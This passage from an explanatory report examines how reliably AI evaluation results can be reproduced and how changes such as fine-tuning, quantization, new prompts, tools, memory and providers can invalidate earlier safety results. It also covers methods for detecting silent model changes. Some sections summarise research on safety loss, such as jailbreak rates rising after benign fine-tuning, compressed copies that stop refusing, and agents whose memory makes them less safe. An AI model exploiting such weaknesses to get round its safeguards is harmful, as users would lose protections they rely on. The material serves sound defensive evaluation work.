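| Reproducibility | Flag a result if its record lacks the temperature or the maximum answer length. For agent tests, also require the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. | Ignores other settings, such as the random seed and the hardware |
| Completeness | Average 28 documentation fields for each test, counting a partly filled field as a fraction. | Measures whether documentation exists, not whether the test is any good |
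| Provenance | Show whether the developer, an outside party or both together reported the score, whether anyone else has reported it, and which risks the test relates to. | Relies on what reporters say about their own relationship to the developer |
| Comparability | Flag scores that differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, either between one reporter's setups or between reporters. | Uses one threshold for every metric and ignores chance |

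For ordinary question-and-answer tests, the reproducibility rule doesn't require a record to name the harness. An MMLU record for LLaMA 65B could meet the rule by giving a temperature and a maximum length, yet omit the harness, which explained the 15-point gap.

Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation. Partly for this reason, the website gives no grades or pass marks, though they admit they can't fully prevent the misreading.

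The comparability rule suits safety tests poorly. The software would flag LLaMA 65B's two scores because they differ by 14.9% of the range from 0 to 100. But suppose another laboratory ran the hospital's test on model A and found harmful advice in 6% of the answers instead of 2%. The software would not flag these scores, which differ by only 4% of the range, even though the second laboratory found three times as many harmful answers. With 2,000 questions in each test, the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points, so the 4-point gap is more than six times the standard error and far too large to be due to chance.

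Small tests have the opposite problem. If two laboratories each drew 100 self-harm questions from the same large pool, and the model's true failure rate was 12%, their results would differ by more than 5 percentage points about a quarter of the time by chance alone. The rule also doesn't naturally apply to perplexity, which has no maximum and therefore no range. For failure rates, the hospital would do better to compare the difference with its standard error and look at the ratio between the two rates.

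### What the audit found

Reuel and colleagues applied the four signals to all 101,955 results on the website on 4 June 2026, which came from 30 organisations. These results covered 50,461 distinct combinations of model, test and metric. Of those combinations, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one of the fields the reproducibility rule requires. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. No record of an agent test included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run.

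For 180 pairs of a model and a test, the website had results from both the model's developer and outsiders. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average. Some of the missing settings may exist in a paper or log that nobody copied into the record, so the audit shows only what a user of the website can find.

The median test had 10.7% of its documentation, equivalent to 3 of 28 fields. This figure is a limited measure of how well evaluators document their tests, because most of the fields come from descriptions that a separate program compiles from papers and data repositories. Only 211 of the 635 tests had a description. The median test did not, which accounts for most of its low score. Among the tests reported for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and those without scored 11%. If the program described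 about 110 more tests equally well, the median would probably jump, even if evaluators wrote nothing new.

The audit also found that 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of a model and a test had only one reporter. Among the rest, the software found 181 groups of scores from several organisations for the same model, test and metric. In 94 of these groups (51.9%), the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold.

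Reuel and colleagues also give a much lower figure for disagreement, 7.2%, and call the two equivalent without reconciling them. The 51.9% is a share of the 181 groups, while the 7.2% is a share of the roughly 898 pairs (1.8% of 49,865) that had more than one reporter, which comes to about 65 pairs. A pair can contain several metrics, so the 94 conflicting groups could easily fall within 65 pairs. But 181 groups can cover at most 181 pairs, which leaves at least 700 pairs in which the software had no matching scores to compare. The reporters in those pairs presumably used different metrics. For example, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the website keeps HELM's score for step-by-step reasoning separate from plain accuracy. The 7.2% in effect counts all these pairs as agreeing, so the 51.9% is the better guide to how often results conflict when they can be compared.

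Even so, the 181 groups are a tiny and unrepresentative part of the collection, because people tend to retest popular models on popular tests. Errors in matching names may also have created some of the conflicts. For example, the website lists two MMLU-Pro scores for "Llama 3.2", 20.9% from one organisation and 61.8% from another. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may not have tested the same model.

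The audit therefore doesn't show that half of all published scores are wrong, but it does give good reason not to assume that a second evaluator would get the same score. For the 98.2% with one reporter, there is no evidence either way. The hospital can take some comfort that the only reporter of a safety result is unlikely to be the developer. Developers were the only source for 0.8% of results on safety tests, compared with 15.1% on agent tests.

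### Rerunning HELM's tests

Batzner and colleagues reran 14 of HELM's tests on three small open models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) and compared the results with HELM's official records, question by question. They matched questions by the code computed from each question's text, then counted how often the two scores were identical. This matching worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and test.

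All three failures came from one test of whether two product listings describe the same item. The official record and the rerun used the same 1,000 question identifiers but had no questions in common. The harness builds a table of product pairs and samples it by position, with a fixed seed so that it picks the same positions every time. A newer version of pandas, a data-handling library, had ordered the rows differently, so the same positions held different pairs. Batzner and colleagues confirmed this by running the test with both the old and the new software. An analyst who matched the questions by identifier would have compared answers to unrelated questions without noticing.

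The largest disagreement among the other 39 was for Pythia on a reasoning test. All of its official answers were blank and scored zero. The model had produced text, but each answer began with a line break, which the harness treated as a stop signal, discarding the rest. The rerun used different software to serve the model, and there the answers were kept and received low scores. The stored records showed the blank answers, but the researchers needed HELM's own files and source code to find the cause. In a safety test, blank answers could pass as harmless, just as ungraded ones can.

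On a test of factual knowledge, the two sets of scores agreed about 92% of the time for all three models. Some disagreement was inevitable because the temperature was set to 1, which made the answers partly random. If a model has a probability p of getting a question right, two independent runs will agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², the chance that both succeed plus the chance that both fail. This is 82% at p = 10% and 50% at p = 50%. The formula gives 92% when p is about 4% on every question. When questions vary in difficulty, agreement is higher than the average success rate would suggest, because both runs tend to get the easy ones right and the hard ones wrong. The formula applies only approximately here, because the official record stored one answer per question and the rerun stored five.

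Smaller differences remained, mostly for Pythia, and the researchers couldn't explain them from the records. IBM Research says the results align nicely overall. This is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable because HELM publishes unusually full records, anyone can download the three models, and each question needed a single short answer. The reruns provide little evidence about agents or about answers graded by an AI judge.

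### What a record needs before comparison

To compare two models, the hospital needs records in which the model is the only thing that differs. To check one laboratory's result against another's, it needs records in which nothing differs except who ran the test. No registry described so far enforces a minimum for this. Judging by the failures above, both records should contain at least these details:

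| Detail | Entry for the hospital's test |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, and how the evaluator reached it | Model A, version of 1 August 2026, through the developer's online service |
| Test version, and which questions the evaluator used | All 2,000 questions, each with a code computed from its text |
| Harness version and full prompt | Inspect AI with its version number, and the text around each question |
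| Scoring rule | What counts as harmful, how refusals and blank answers count, and the judge's name and instructions |
| Metric | Harmful answers divided by all questions, lower is better |
| Settings | Temperature 0, at most 500 tokens, one attempt per question |
| Uncertainty | Standard error of 0.31 percentage points |
| System prompt and safeguards | No system prompt, developer's output filter switched on |

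For an agent, the settings must also include its tools, its limits on time or steps, and how the scaffold manages its memory.

Few stored results would qualify for comparison. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each field was filled in, giving equal weight to each of the 31 reporting formats in their registry. Every record included the model's name, but the temperature and the maximum answer length each appeared in only 23% of records on average.

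If a detail is missing, the hospital can ask the evaluator for it. If the evaluator doesn't know, the hospital should treat the two scores as separate evidence and not subtract one from the other. For this test, it could also run the same 2,000 questions on both models through one harness, which would cost about $84 at the earlier estimate of about $42 a run. Grading the 4,000 answers by the same standard would be harder, taking a clinician about 133 hours at two minutes each.

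## How changes to a model or system affect an earlier result

Suppose the hospital accepts the 2% record for model A but plans to change the setup the laboratory tested. It wants to train the model further on its own patient leaflets, run a smaller copy on its own servers and connect it to the appointment system. Fine-tuning, compression, merging and adapters alter the model's weights. A new system prompt, new tools, different safeguards or a different provider change the system around the model but not its weights. An unannounced update could change either the weights or the surrounding system.

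### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to one task. It can in principle invalidate any earlier result, but capability results often still hold when safeguard results don't. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, compared ordinary Llama 3 models with versions fine-tuned to comply with requests. The fine-tuned versions refused far less often but kept their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry, so only the earlier accuracy scores would still have been roughly right.

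In that case, removing the refusals was the purpose of the training, but fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in 2023 that this can happen even when the data has no harmful content, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same effect in two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, on sentences labelled by sentiment and on computer code. Attacks on the models succeeded more often afterwards, and more often still when the researchers mixed harmful examples into the data.

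The choice of harmless fine-tuning data can greatly affect a model's safety. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) covers three models that accept sound as input. The researchers filtered harmless recordings by proximity, presumably keeping those most similar to harmful ones, and fine-tuned the models on them. The share of successful jailbreaks rose from single digits to as much as 87%. That figure is the worst result across four datasets and two safety tests, and the researchers selected the data to produce a large effect, so most customers should expect a smaller one. Still, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on leaflets about overdoses and self-harm may see a larger effect than a customer who uses mathematics problems, because the leaflets probably resemble harmful requests more closely.

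*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations for why fine-tuning can weaken safety training. Safety training may mainly affect the first few tokens of an answer, or a small share of the weights, so that a little more training is enough to disturb it. A model may also slip back towards what it learned in its original training, which used much more data. Other work points to the fine-tuning data, particularly its similarity to the safety training data. More than one of these explanations may be true.

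Researchers have developed defences against this safety loss. *Unforgotten Safety* treats it as a kind of forgetting and borrows methods from continual learning, which aims to teach a model new tasks without erasing old ones. Most comparisons cover only one type of defence, so it is hard to tell which would suit a particular hospital. According to *SafeTune* (2026), one of the broader comparisons used three families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but included only methods that harden a model against safety loss. *SafeTune*'s software retests each repaired model before deployment. The hospital would need to do the same, since a defence may limit the damage without making the old 2% figure correct.

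### One tested model and the next training run

Test results for the fine-tuned model hold only until someone trains it again. The hospital may retrain whenever its leaflets change, and a company that fine-tunes models for customers runs the same procedure for each customer. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) call the fixed part of this process a model recipe. It consists of the base model, the data, the training procedure and its settings, the software, and a rule for what may vary at random. Each run of a recipe produces one checkpoint, which is a saved set of weights.

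The examples a training run draws from the data, their order, and the starting values of any new weights all vary at random. Two runs of the same recipe can therefore produce very different models, and test results from the first may be weak evidence about the second.

Choi and colleagues measured this with nine models, from BERT-base (110 million parameters) to Qwen3-14B (about 15 billion). They trained each model to detect invented information in answers to questions, using 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 examples. Each combination of model and number of examples was one recipe, which made 36 recipes. They ran each recipe 59 times, with a new random seed each time, for 2,124 runs, and scored every trained model on the same 500 examples. A run failed if its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct answers and on invented ones, was below 70%. Guessing would score 50%.

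For RoBERTa-large with 2,000 examples, most runs scored about 97%, but 12 of the 59 failed, several with scores close to chance. The mean was 88%, a score almost no run achieved. Of the 36 recipes, 27 had a mean above the 70% threshold, but 15 of those failed in more than 10% of runs. A failed detector could easily go unnoticed, because one that flags nothing looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong.

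Readers will struggle to find out how often a published recipe fails. Choi and colleagues also looked up the model cards (the descriptions published alongside models) for 300 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face. They chose the 100 most downloaded in October 2026 and a random 200 from the next 4,900. Four had no card. None of the other 296 cards gave a failure rate, and only three gave results from more than one run. In the random group, 56% of the cards listed the random seed, so many publishers document the training in detail but report only one outcome.

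If a recipe fails with probability p, the chance that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^N. For p = 5% and N = 59, this is 0.95^59, or about 0.0485, so a recipe that failed 5% of the time would pass all 59 runs slightly less than one time in 20. When no run fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%. For 59 runs, that is 1 − 0.05^(1/59), or about 4.95%. For 58 runs, the limit is still above 5%.

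| Runs, all successful | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

The first row describes someone who has read about a single successful checkpoint. That success shows that the recipe can work, but it is weak evidence of how often it might fail.

Choi and colleagues propose that whoever trains a model should publish a recipe card that lists the number of runs, the number that failed, the pass mark, the upper limit on the failure rate, and who decided how much failure is acceptable. Their example cards use 90% confidence, so 59 successful runs give a limit of 3.8% instead of the 4.95% they would give at 95% confidence. A publisher could still leave out failed runs, and an outsider could check the rate only by rerunning the recipe on the same data.

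A recipe card also stops applying when the data changes. BERT-base with 500 examples had no failures in 59 runs on the original task. When Choi and colleagues trained it to find invented information, it failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogues and 5 of 29 on summaries. They also trained for 75 steps instead of 120, so the new data may not explain the whole difference.

The study measured task performance but not refusals or harmful advice, so it provides no estimate of how often retraining damages safety. The same calculation would work with a safety test. The hospital could count a run as failed if the model gave harmful advice on more than 3% of the 2,000 questions. At the earlier estimate of $42 per test, testing 59 runs would cost about $2,500 in addition to the cost of training. A clinician would need about 3,900 hours to grade the 118,000 answers, so the hospital would have to use an AI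 judge for most of them.

### Adapters and merged models

An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. Removing the adapter restores model A, so the old record applies again. While the adapter is attached, it helps produce every answer and can change any kind of result, much as full fine-tuning can.

The adapter's training also affects the result. Choi and colleagues trained adapters for Mistral-7B with two recipes, and 21% of runs failed with the first and 2% with the second, which used larger adapters, longer training and a lower learning rate. No Qwen3-14B run failed with either recipe. These figures again measure task performance. A record that lists only "Mistral-7B with an adapter" would omit most of what determines the result.

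Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. Nobody can calculate the merged model's failure rate from those of the original models, because a failure rate depends on all the weights in combination. Experience with fine-tuning is probably the best guide to merging, and it gives no reason to assume that merging two models with good safety records produces a safe model.

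### Compression

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of 16 values and takes up about a quarter of the space. People often check that the copy is still capable but only assume that it still refuses the same requests.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested that assumption on 45 compressed copies of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. A copy counted as a "hidden danger" if its answer quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points but its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Nine copies met this definition, and a tenth came close. In the table, the names in brackets are compression methods or file types.

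| Compression | Copies | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusals, by AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| 6-bit (Q6_K) | 6 | 0 | 1.8 points |
| 5-bit (Q5_K_M) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| 3-bit (Q3_K_S) | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| 2-bit (Q2_K) | 6 | 1 | 16.4 points |
| 4-bit (AWQ) | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| 4-bit (GPTQ) | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

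The refusal rate stayed close to the earlier result in the first four rows, although Kadadekar rejected one of the Q4_K_M copies after further safety checks. Methods with the same number of bits gave very different results. The worst case was a GPTQ copy of the smallest Llama 3.2 model, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8. The 68-point drop is based on the refusal measure used to define hidden dangers, which can show larger changes than the AI judge does, so the small changes in the first four rows may be slightly understated. For some models, Kadadekar had no uncompressed original and used the most precise copy available as the baseline.

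Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that compression can either increase or decrease refusals. This smaller but more carefully controlled study used three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and preregistered its main tests. In one test, Kaya gave each model 562 harmful requests and supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. In the other, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote their answers from the start. An AI judge decided whether each answer did what the prompt asked.

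| Model | 4-bit copy, answer begun for it | 4-bit copy, own answer to jailbreak | 8-bit copy, answer begun for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 points | −2.3 points | +0.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 points | −10.3 points | −1.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 points | +3.8 points | −1.2 points |

Only the changes for Qwen2.5-3B (+6.2 points) and the compressed Llama (−10.3 points) were statistically significant in the planned tests. When Kaya labelled a sample of answers by hand, the estimate for Qwen2.5-3B rose to 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error (6 to 33). The compressed Llama complied with fewer jailbreak prompts (34.8% instead of 45.0%), but it also refused more harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks.

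The 8-bit copies show that a rate can stay about the same while individual answers change. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge's verdict changed on 9.6% of the prompts, but about as many answers became harmful as became harmless, so the overall rate of harmful answers barely changed. The hospital might likewise find that an 8-bit copy of model A still fails on about 2% of questions, but not the same 40. If it had used the item-level results to write special instructions for the original 40, it would need a new list. The effect is probably smaller for ordinary questions, because starting the answer for the model, as this test did, makes close calls more common.

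To find out why the two shifts occurred, Kaya also tested whether any change to the weights as large as the rounding error would have the same effect. When Kaya altered the weights by that amount in random patterns, the effects averaged out to nearly zero. Reversing the real rounding error reversed the direction of the estimated shift, and halving it roughly halved the shift. The shifts depended on the specific pattern of rounding errors, which differs from one compressed copy to another.

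This may help explain why the two studies disagree about Llama-3.2-3B. The refusal rate of Kadadekar's AWQ copy was nearly 23 points lower than the baseline's, while Kaya's AWQ copy showed no such loss on jailbreak prompts. The studies also used different prompts, so the comparison is loose. A record for a compressed model should still identify the exact file, because copies labelled "4-bit" or "AWQ" can behave differently.

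Examining a model's internals cannot yet reliably replace a new test. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) measured how clearly Llama-3.1-8B distinguishes harmful from harmless content internally, and compression to 4 bits changed the measure by at most 4.4%. That is encouraging, but Kadadekar found that the internal direction associated with refusal stayed almost the same in every copy examined, including those that had largely stopped refusing.

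### System prompts and settings

A new system prompt becomes part of the input for every answer, though it doesn't change the model's weights. Tendency and safeguard results are the most likely to change, because the prompt may include instructions for the cases that the test covered. For example, model A's 12% failure rate on self-harm questions might fall if the prompt included an instruction to direct anyone in distress to a crisis line, or rise if it included an instruction always to give a direct answer.

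The best available evidence is indirect. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which researchers reworded requests to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The models complied fully or partly in fewer than 6% of cases, but about a third of the requests they refused were unstable under rewording. Rewriting the models' standing instructions can probably have a similar effect, though the researchers didn't test that.

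Some models also have an optional "thinking" mode, in which they write out their reasoning before they answer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares the share of unsafe answers from Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, using the same weights. It also judges the reasoning separately from the answer, which matters if the hospital intends to show patients both. If a record names the model but not the mode, readers can't tell which of two rather different systems was tested.

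Capability results on short questions seem to be less sensitive. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that, in tests by the research organisation Epoch AI, one model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, depending on the configuration. A six-point spread could change a ranking, but it would not change the general conclusion that the model is good at such questions.

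### Tools, scaffolds and memory

A new scaffold can change a capability result much more. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same games, described above, are an extreme case, but Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* also finds that scaffolds strongly affect agents' test results. An old capability score from a basic scaffold may therefore be too low, which matters most when someone has used it to argue that a model can't do something dangerous.

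Tools also create failures that the earlier test didn't cover. Model A's 2% result measures only harmful advice. If the hospital lets the model book and cancel appointments, a patient may lose an urgent appointment even though everything the model writes is harmless. The old result isn't wrong, but it doesn't measure this risk.

Some agents keep changing after deployment. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, surveyed 683 papers on agents that update their own memory, skills, tools or weights as they work. In some tests, experience from harmless tasks made such agents less safe. This can happen when an agent stores information that was appropriate in one situation and then applies it more widely. For example, the hospital's assistant might save a nurse's instruction to leave out a standard warning for one patient, and later leave it out for everyone.

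An agent with long-term memory can stop behaving as its registry record describes, even when the model, tools and system prompt all keep the same names. Chen and colleagues argue for testing such an agent repeatedly over time, and for checking that a harmful memory stays gone after someone removes it. They found little research on whether such repairs last. A hospital that switched off its agent's long-term memory would avoid much of the problem.

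### Altered safeguards

Bowen and colleagues recommend testing models before and after developers apply safeguards. The first test estimates what an attacker could do after bypassing the safeguards, and its result still holds when someone changes a filter. The second shows how well the safeguards work, but its result may not hold once someone adds, removes or replaces one.

For example, in a test of four models that were current at the time, GPT-4o complied with about half of 39 dangerous chemistry questions, while o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 10% to 15%. On multiple-choice questions in the same field, which models rarely refuse, o1 and GPT-4o scored between 70% and 75%, higher than the other two. o1's refusals therefore mattered more than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, because removing its safeguards would have exposed more knowledge. These figures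 are rough, since 10% to 15% of 39 questions is only about four to six answers.

Labels such as "without safeguards" can be misleading too. Bowen and colleagues point out that Meta described some of its tests as having no guardrails, although the models still refused some requests. A user who took those scores as a measure of the models' full capability might underestimate that capability.

A safeguard can also belong to the company that hosts the model, and a tester may not know about it. In the tests for *Code as a Weapon* (2026), 123 requests to the open model gpt-oss-120b kept producing errors. The researchers concluded that a host's filter had blocked the requests before they reached the model. Of these, 115 came from a single set of 520 harmful requests, so the filter blocked 22% of that set. A tester who counted the blocked requests as refusals by the model would overstate how often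 the model itself refuses, and the hospital would not have the filter's protection if it ran the same weights itself.

*RefusalBench* (2026) raises the same problem for commercial models. On biology prompts, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for other developers' models. The researchers attribute this to Anthropic's whole service, including any filters, because an outsider can't separate their effects from those of the model's training.

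### A different provider

Companies that offer the same open model under the same name may return different answers, though a hospital using the model might reasonably expect identical ones. *DiFR* (2025) compares five public services running Llama 3.1 8B on the same 2,000 prompts at a temperature of zero. The providers differed substantially in how far their output diverged from that of a reference copy. Heavy compression could be the cause, but so could a harmless difference in how a provider formats conversations.

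*Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, from the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, reports widespread differences between the developer's official service and other companies' versions of the models. The developer traced many of the complaints it investigated to wrong settings for how the model chooses words. It competes with those companies for customers, so it stands to gain from the finding, but wrong settings are a plausible cause and easy to correct.

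The programmer Simon Willison observed that knowing how far a host has compressed a model isn't always enough to predict its performance. He considers tool use particularly vulnerable, because models learn specific conventions for calling tools and a host may not reproduce them exactly. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that hosts also differ in how much text they accept at once and how they report errors. A result from long conversations may therefore not hold on a host that accepts less text. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the hosts' answers were equally good or equally safe. They work for a company that measures such services and routes requests between them.

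Results can also hold up across providers. *KBF* (2026) presents a method for identifying a model by asking it questions at the edge of its knowledge, and tests it on five providers of GLM-4.7 and four of DeepSeek-V3.2, several of which were running compressed versions. No provider gave enough mismatched answers to fail the main check, although one provider of DeepSeek-V3.2 stood out from the rest. These results suggest that each provider was running the model it claimed to run, but they are weaker evidence that the model still refused the same requests.

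*Token Arena* (2026) proposes a way for users to check a provider without repeating every safety test. On 1,024 fixed prompts, it compares the probabilities that the provider's service gives to possible next tokens with those from the developer's own service, and it calls the provider's service "faithful" if it scores at least 99.5 out of 100. A high score would be good evidence that little has changed, but it may not be enough to show that refusals are unchanged. When Kaya applied only half of the rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B, the probabilities of ordinary text hardly changed, yet the model complied with jailbreaks 5.8 points less often.

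*Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) instead estimates how far any score of a chosen type could differ between the original model and the version in use. If the estimate for model A is at most 1 percentage point, the 2% failure rate would be between 1% and 3% at the new provider. If the estimate is 5 points, the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 7%, a range too wide to help the hospital. The method will therefore be most useful for low failure rates when the two versions are almost identical.

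### Unannounced updates

A provider can replace a model, its settings or its filters without changing the name. Any kind of result may then be out of date, and nothing prompts the hospital to check. Dated versions such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" reduce this risk for the model, but they may not cover the filters around it.

Few studies have measured how often this happens. *KBF* followed eleven services and found that one, running Qwen3.5-397B, had drifted by the ninth week. It disagreed with its own earlier answers on 7.8% of questions, up from 1.7%. For a single service, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2.3% of the time, but the chance of seeing at least one among eleven is about 23%. The same shift also appeared on the developer's official service, which makes a real change more likely. The other ten services showed no detectable drift, although the questions tested knowledge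 and could have missed a change in refusals.

### Which results are at risk

The ratings below describe how strong the evidence is that a change can affect the result, not how large the effect usually is.

| Change | Result most at risk | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Safeguard and tendency | Strong, including for harmless data, but the size of the loss is hard to predict |
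| Retraining with the same recipe | Capability at the trained task | Strong for one task and models up to 15 billion parameters; no measurements of refusals |
| Adapter | Same as fine-tuning | Moderate for task performance, weaker for safety |
| Merging | All three | Weak, mostly inferred from fine-tuning |
| Compression to 8 bits | Individual answers; overall rates mostly held up | Moderate, from small models |
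| Compression to 4 bits or fewer | Safeguard, in either direction | Strong for some methods, from small models |
| New system prompt or thinking mode | Tendency and safeguard | Weak to moderate, mostly from reworded requests |
| New tools or scaffold | Capability, and tendency once the model can act | Strong for capability, weaker for safety |
| Memory that the agent updates | Tendency and safeguard | Moderate for harm, weak for lasting repairs |
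| Altered safeguards | Safeguard; capability tested without safeguards should hold | Strong, since the change removes part of what the evaluator tested |
| Different provider | Any, especially tool use and refusals that depend on a filter | Strong that outputs can differ, weak on safety |
| Unannounced update | Any | Weak, with one apparent case among eleven services |

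## Deciding what to test again, and testing with fewer items

For each planned change to model A, the hospital can work out which results in the record the change puts in doubt and rerun only those tests, sometimes with fewer questions. The evidence that such changes can weaken safety is a reason to retest, but repeating every test after each change would waste most of the record's value.

### A retest procedure

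The procedure has five steps:

1. Confirm that the model in hand is the one the laboratory tested.
2. List every difference between the tested system and the planned one, including differences the hospital didn't choose, such as the loss of a provider's filter.
3. For each difference, name the assumption that must hold for the old result to carry over.
4. Rerun the tests that rest on any assumption now in doubt.
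5. If the new results differ from the old ones by more than a limit set in advance, retest more widely.

*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that update themselves, applies much the same logic. It says engineers can reuse safety evidence only while the assumptions behind it hold, and it lists what to check after each kind of change. If a robot's interfaces change, for example, engineers should recheck its sensors, motor limits and control timing. One system in the survey, KnowBody, does part of this automatically. When it revises its estimate of the robot's body, it suspends the rules that depend on that estimate until it has revalidated them. The list is the survey's own synthesis and nobody has tested it as a procedure, but it transfers easily to the hospital.

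| Change | Assumption behind reuse | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training on leaflets | The model is as cautious as before | All 2,000 questions and any safeguard tests |
| 8-bit copy | Rounding the weights leaves the failure rate about the same | The same questions, compared answer by answer |
| New system prompt | The prompt doesn't affect answers on sensitive topics | The medical and self-harm questions |
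| Own servers | The developer's output filter did not lower the 2% | Questions the filter blocked, or all of them if the log doesn't identify these |
| Appointment tool | Harm can come only from what the model writes | Nothing old; bookings and cancellations need a new test |

The hospital should run these tests on the finished system, because changes can interact. For example, compression might harm the fine-tuned version even if it doesn't harm model A. If the finished system does worse, the hospital can undo the changes one at a time to find the cause.

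The hospital could start by rerunning all 100 self-harm questions, of which model A failed 12. It might decide beforehand that 20 or more failures would lead it to rerun the medical questions, and then the rest. This would be better than rerunning only the 40 questions that model A failed, because any new failures must be among the other 1,960.

Small losses can also accumulate. If the hospital accepts any update that is at most 1 percentage point worse than the version before, five updates could raise the failure rate from 2% to 7% without failing any comparison. The hospital can avoid this by comparing every update with the version of model A that the laboratory tested. The risk of a wrong approval also grows with each update. Zhou and colleagues use a standard bound, under which the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the chances in each round. If each of ten updates has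 a 5% chance of being wrongly approved, the chance of at least one wrong approval could be as high as 50%.

If staff rewrite the system prompt until the model passes the 2,000 questions, a pass is no longer independent evidence, so they would need new questions for the final check.

### Checking which model a service is running

Anyone who has a model's weights can confirm its identity by computing a short code from the file and comparing it with the code in the record, if the evaluator stored one. A customer of an online service sees only the output, which can vary from run to run even when nothing has changed. The customer therefore has to test whether a sample of the service's current output differs from a sample from a trusted reference by more than chance would explain.

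Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare passages of text. In their main experiments they sent 25 prompts to each of two models, about ten times per prompt, and cut the answers off at 50 tokens. They count two answers to the same prompt as similar according to the number of positions where both have the same token. The test statistic is:

average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples

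If both samples come from the same model, answers in one sample resemble those in the other about as much as they resemble each other, so the result is close to zero. To see how large the result could be by chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recalculate it each time. In simulations, the test's median detection rate for compressed and watermarked models was 77.4%, so a pass doesn't prove that nothing has changed. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services offering Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

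Some services also report the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest next tokens. These contain much more information than the text alone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, several times in each of two periods. For each token i they average the log probability in each period, giving a₁ᵢ and a₂ᵢ, and then average the absolute differences over all n tokens that appeared:

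S = (1/n) × Σ |a₁ᵢ − a₂ᵢ|

Shuffling again shows how large S could be by chance. On small models that the researchers had altered themselves, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. One request an hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

Chauvin and colleagues followed 189 services for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. This is much more evidence of unannounced updates than the one apparent case among eleven services described earlier. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, and none affected the 19 OpenAI services. The researchers asked some providers about them, but none confirmed a change. Some of the changes may have been to hardware or software rather than to the model. The method also requires log probabilities, and only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through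 OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported them.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement by using prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At a temperature of zero, a model normally begins its answer the same way every time, but on these prompts tiny fluctuations can change which token it produces. Even a small change to the weights tends to make the model produce only one of the two. To find such prompts, the auditor sends many short inputs three times each and keeps those that produce different answers. The auditor then collects 50 answers to each of five prompts as a reference, and three answers to each at every later check.

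Several prompts are necessary because three answers per prompt are too few to rely on. If two tokens are equally likely to come first, all three answers will begin with the same token in 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% of checks, even if nothing has changed. Averaging over five prompts reduces false alarms. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One change matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

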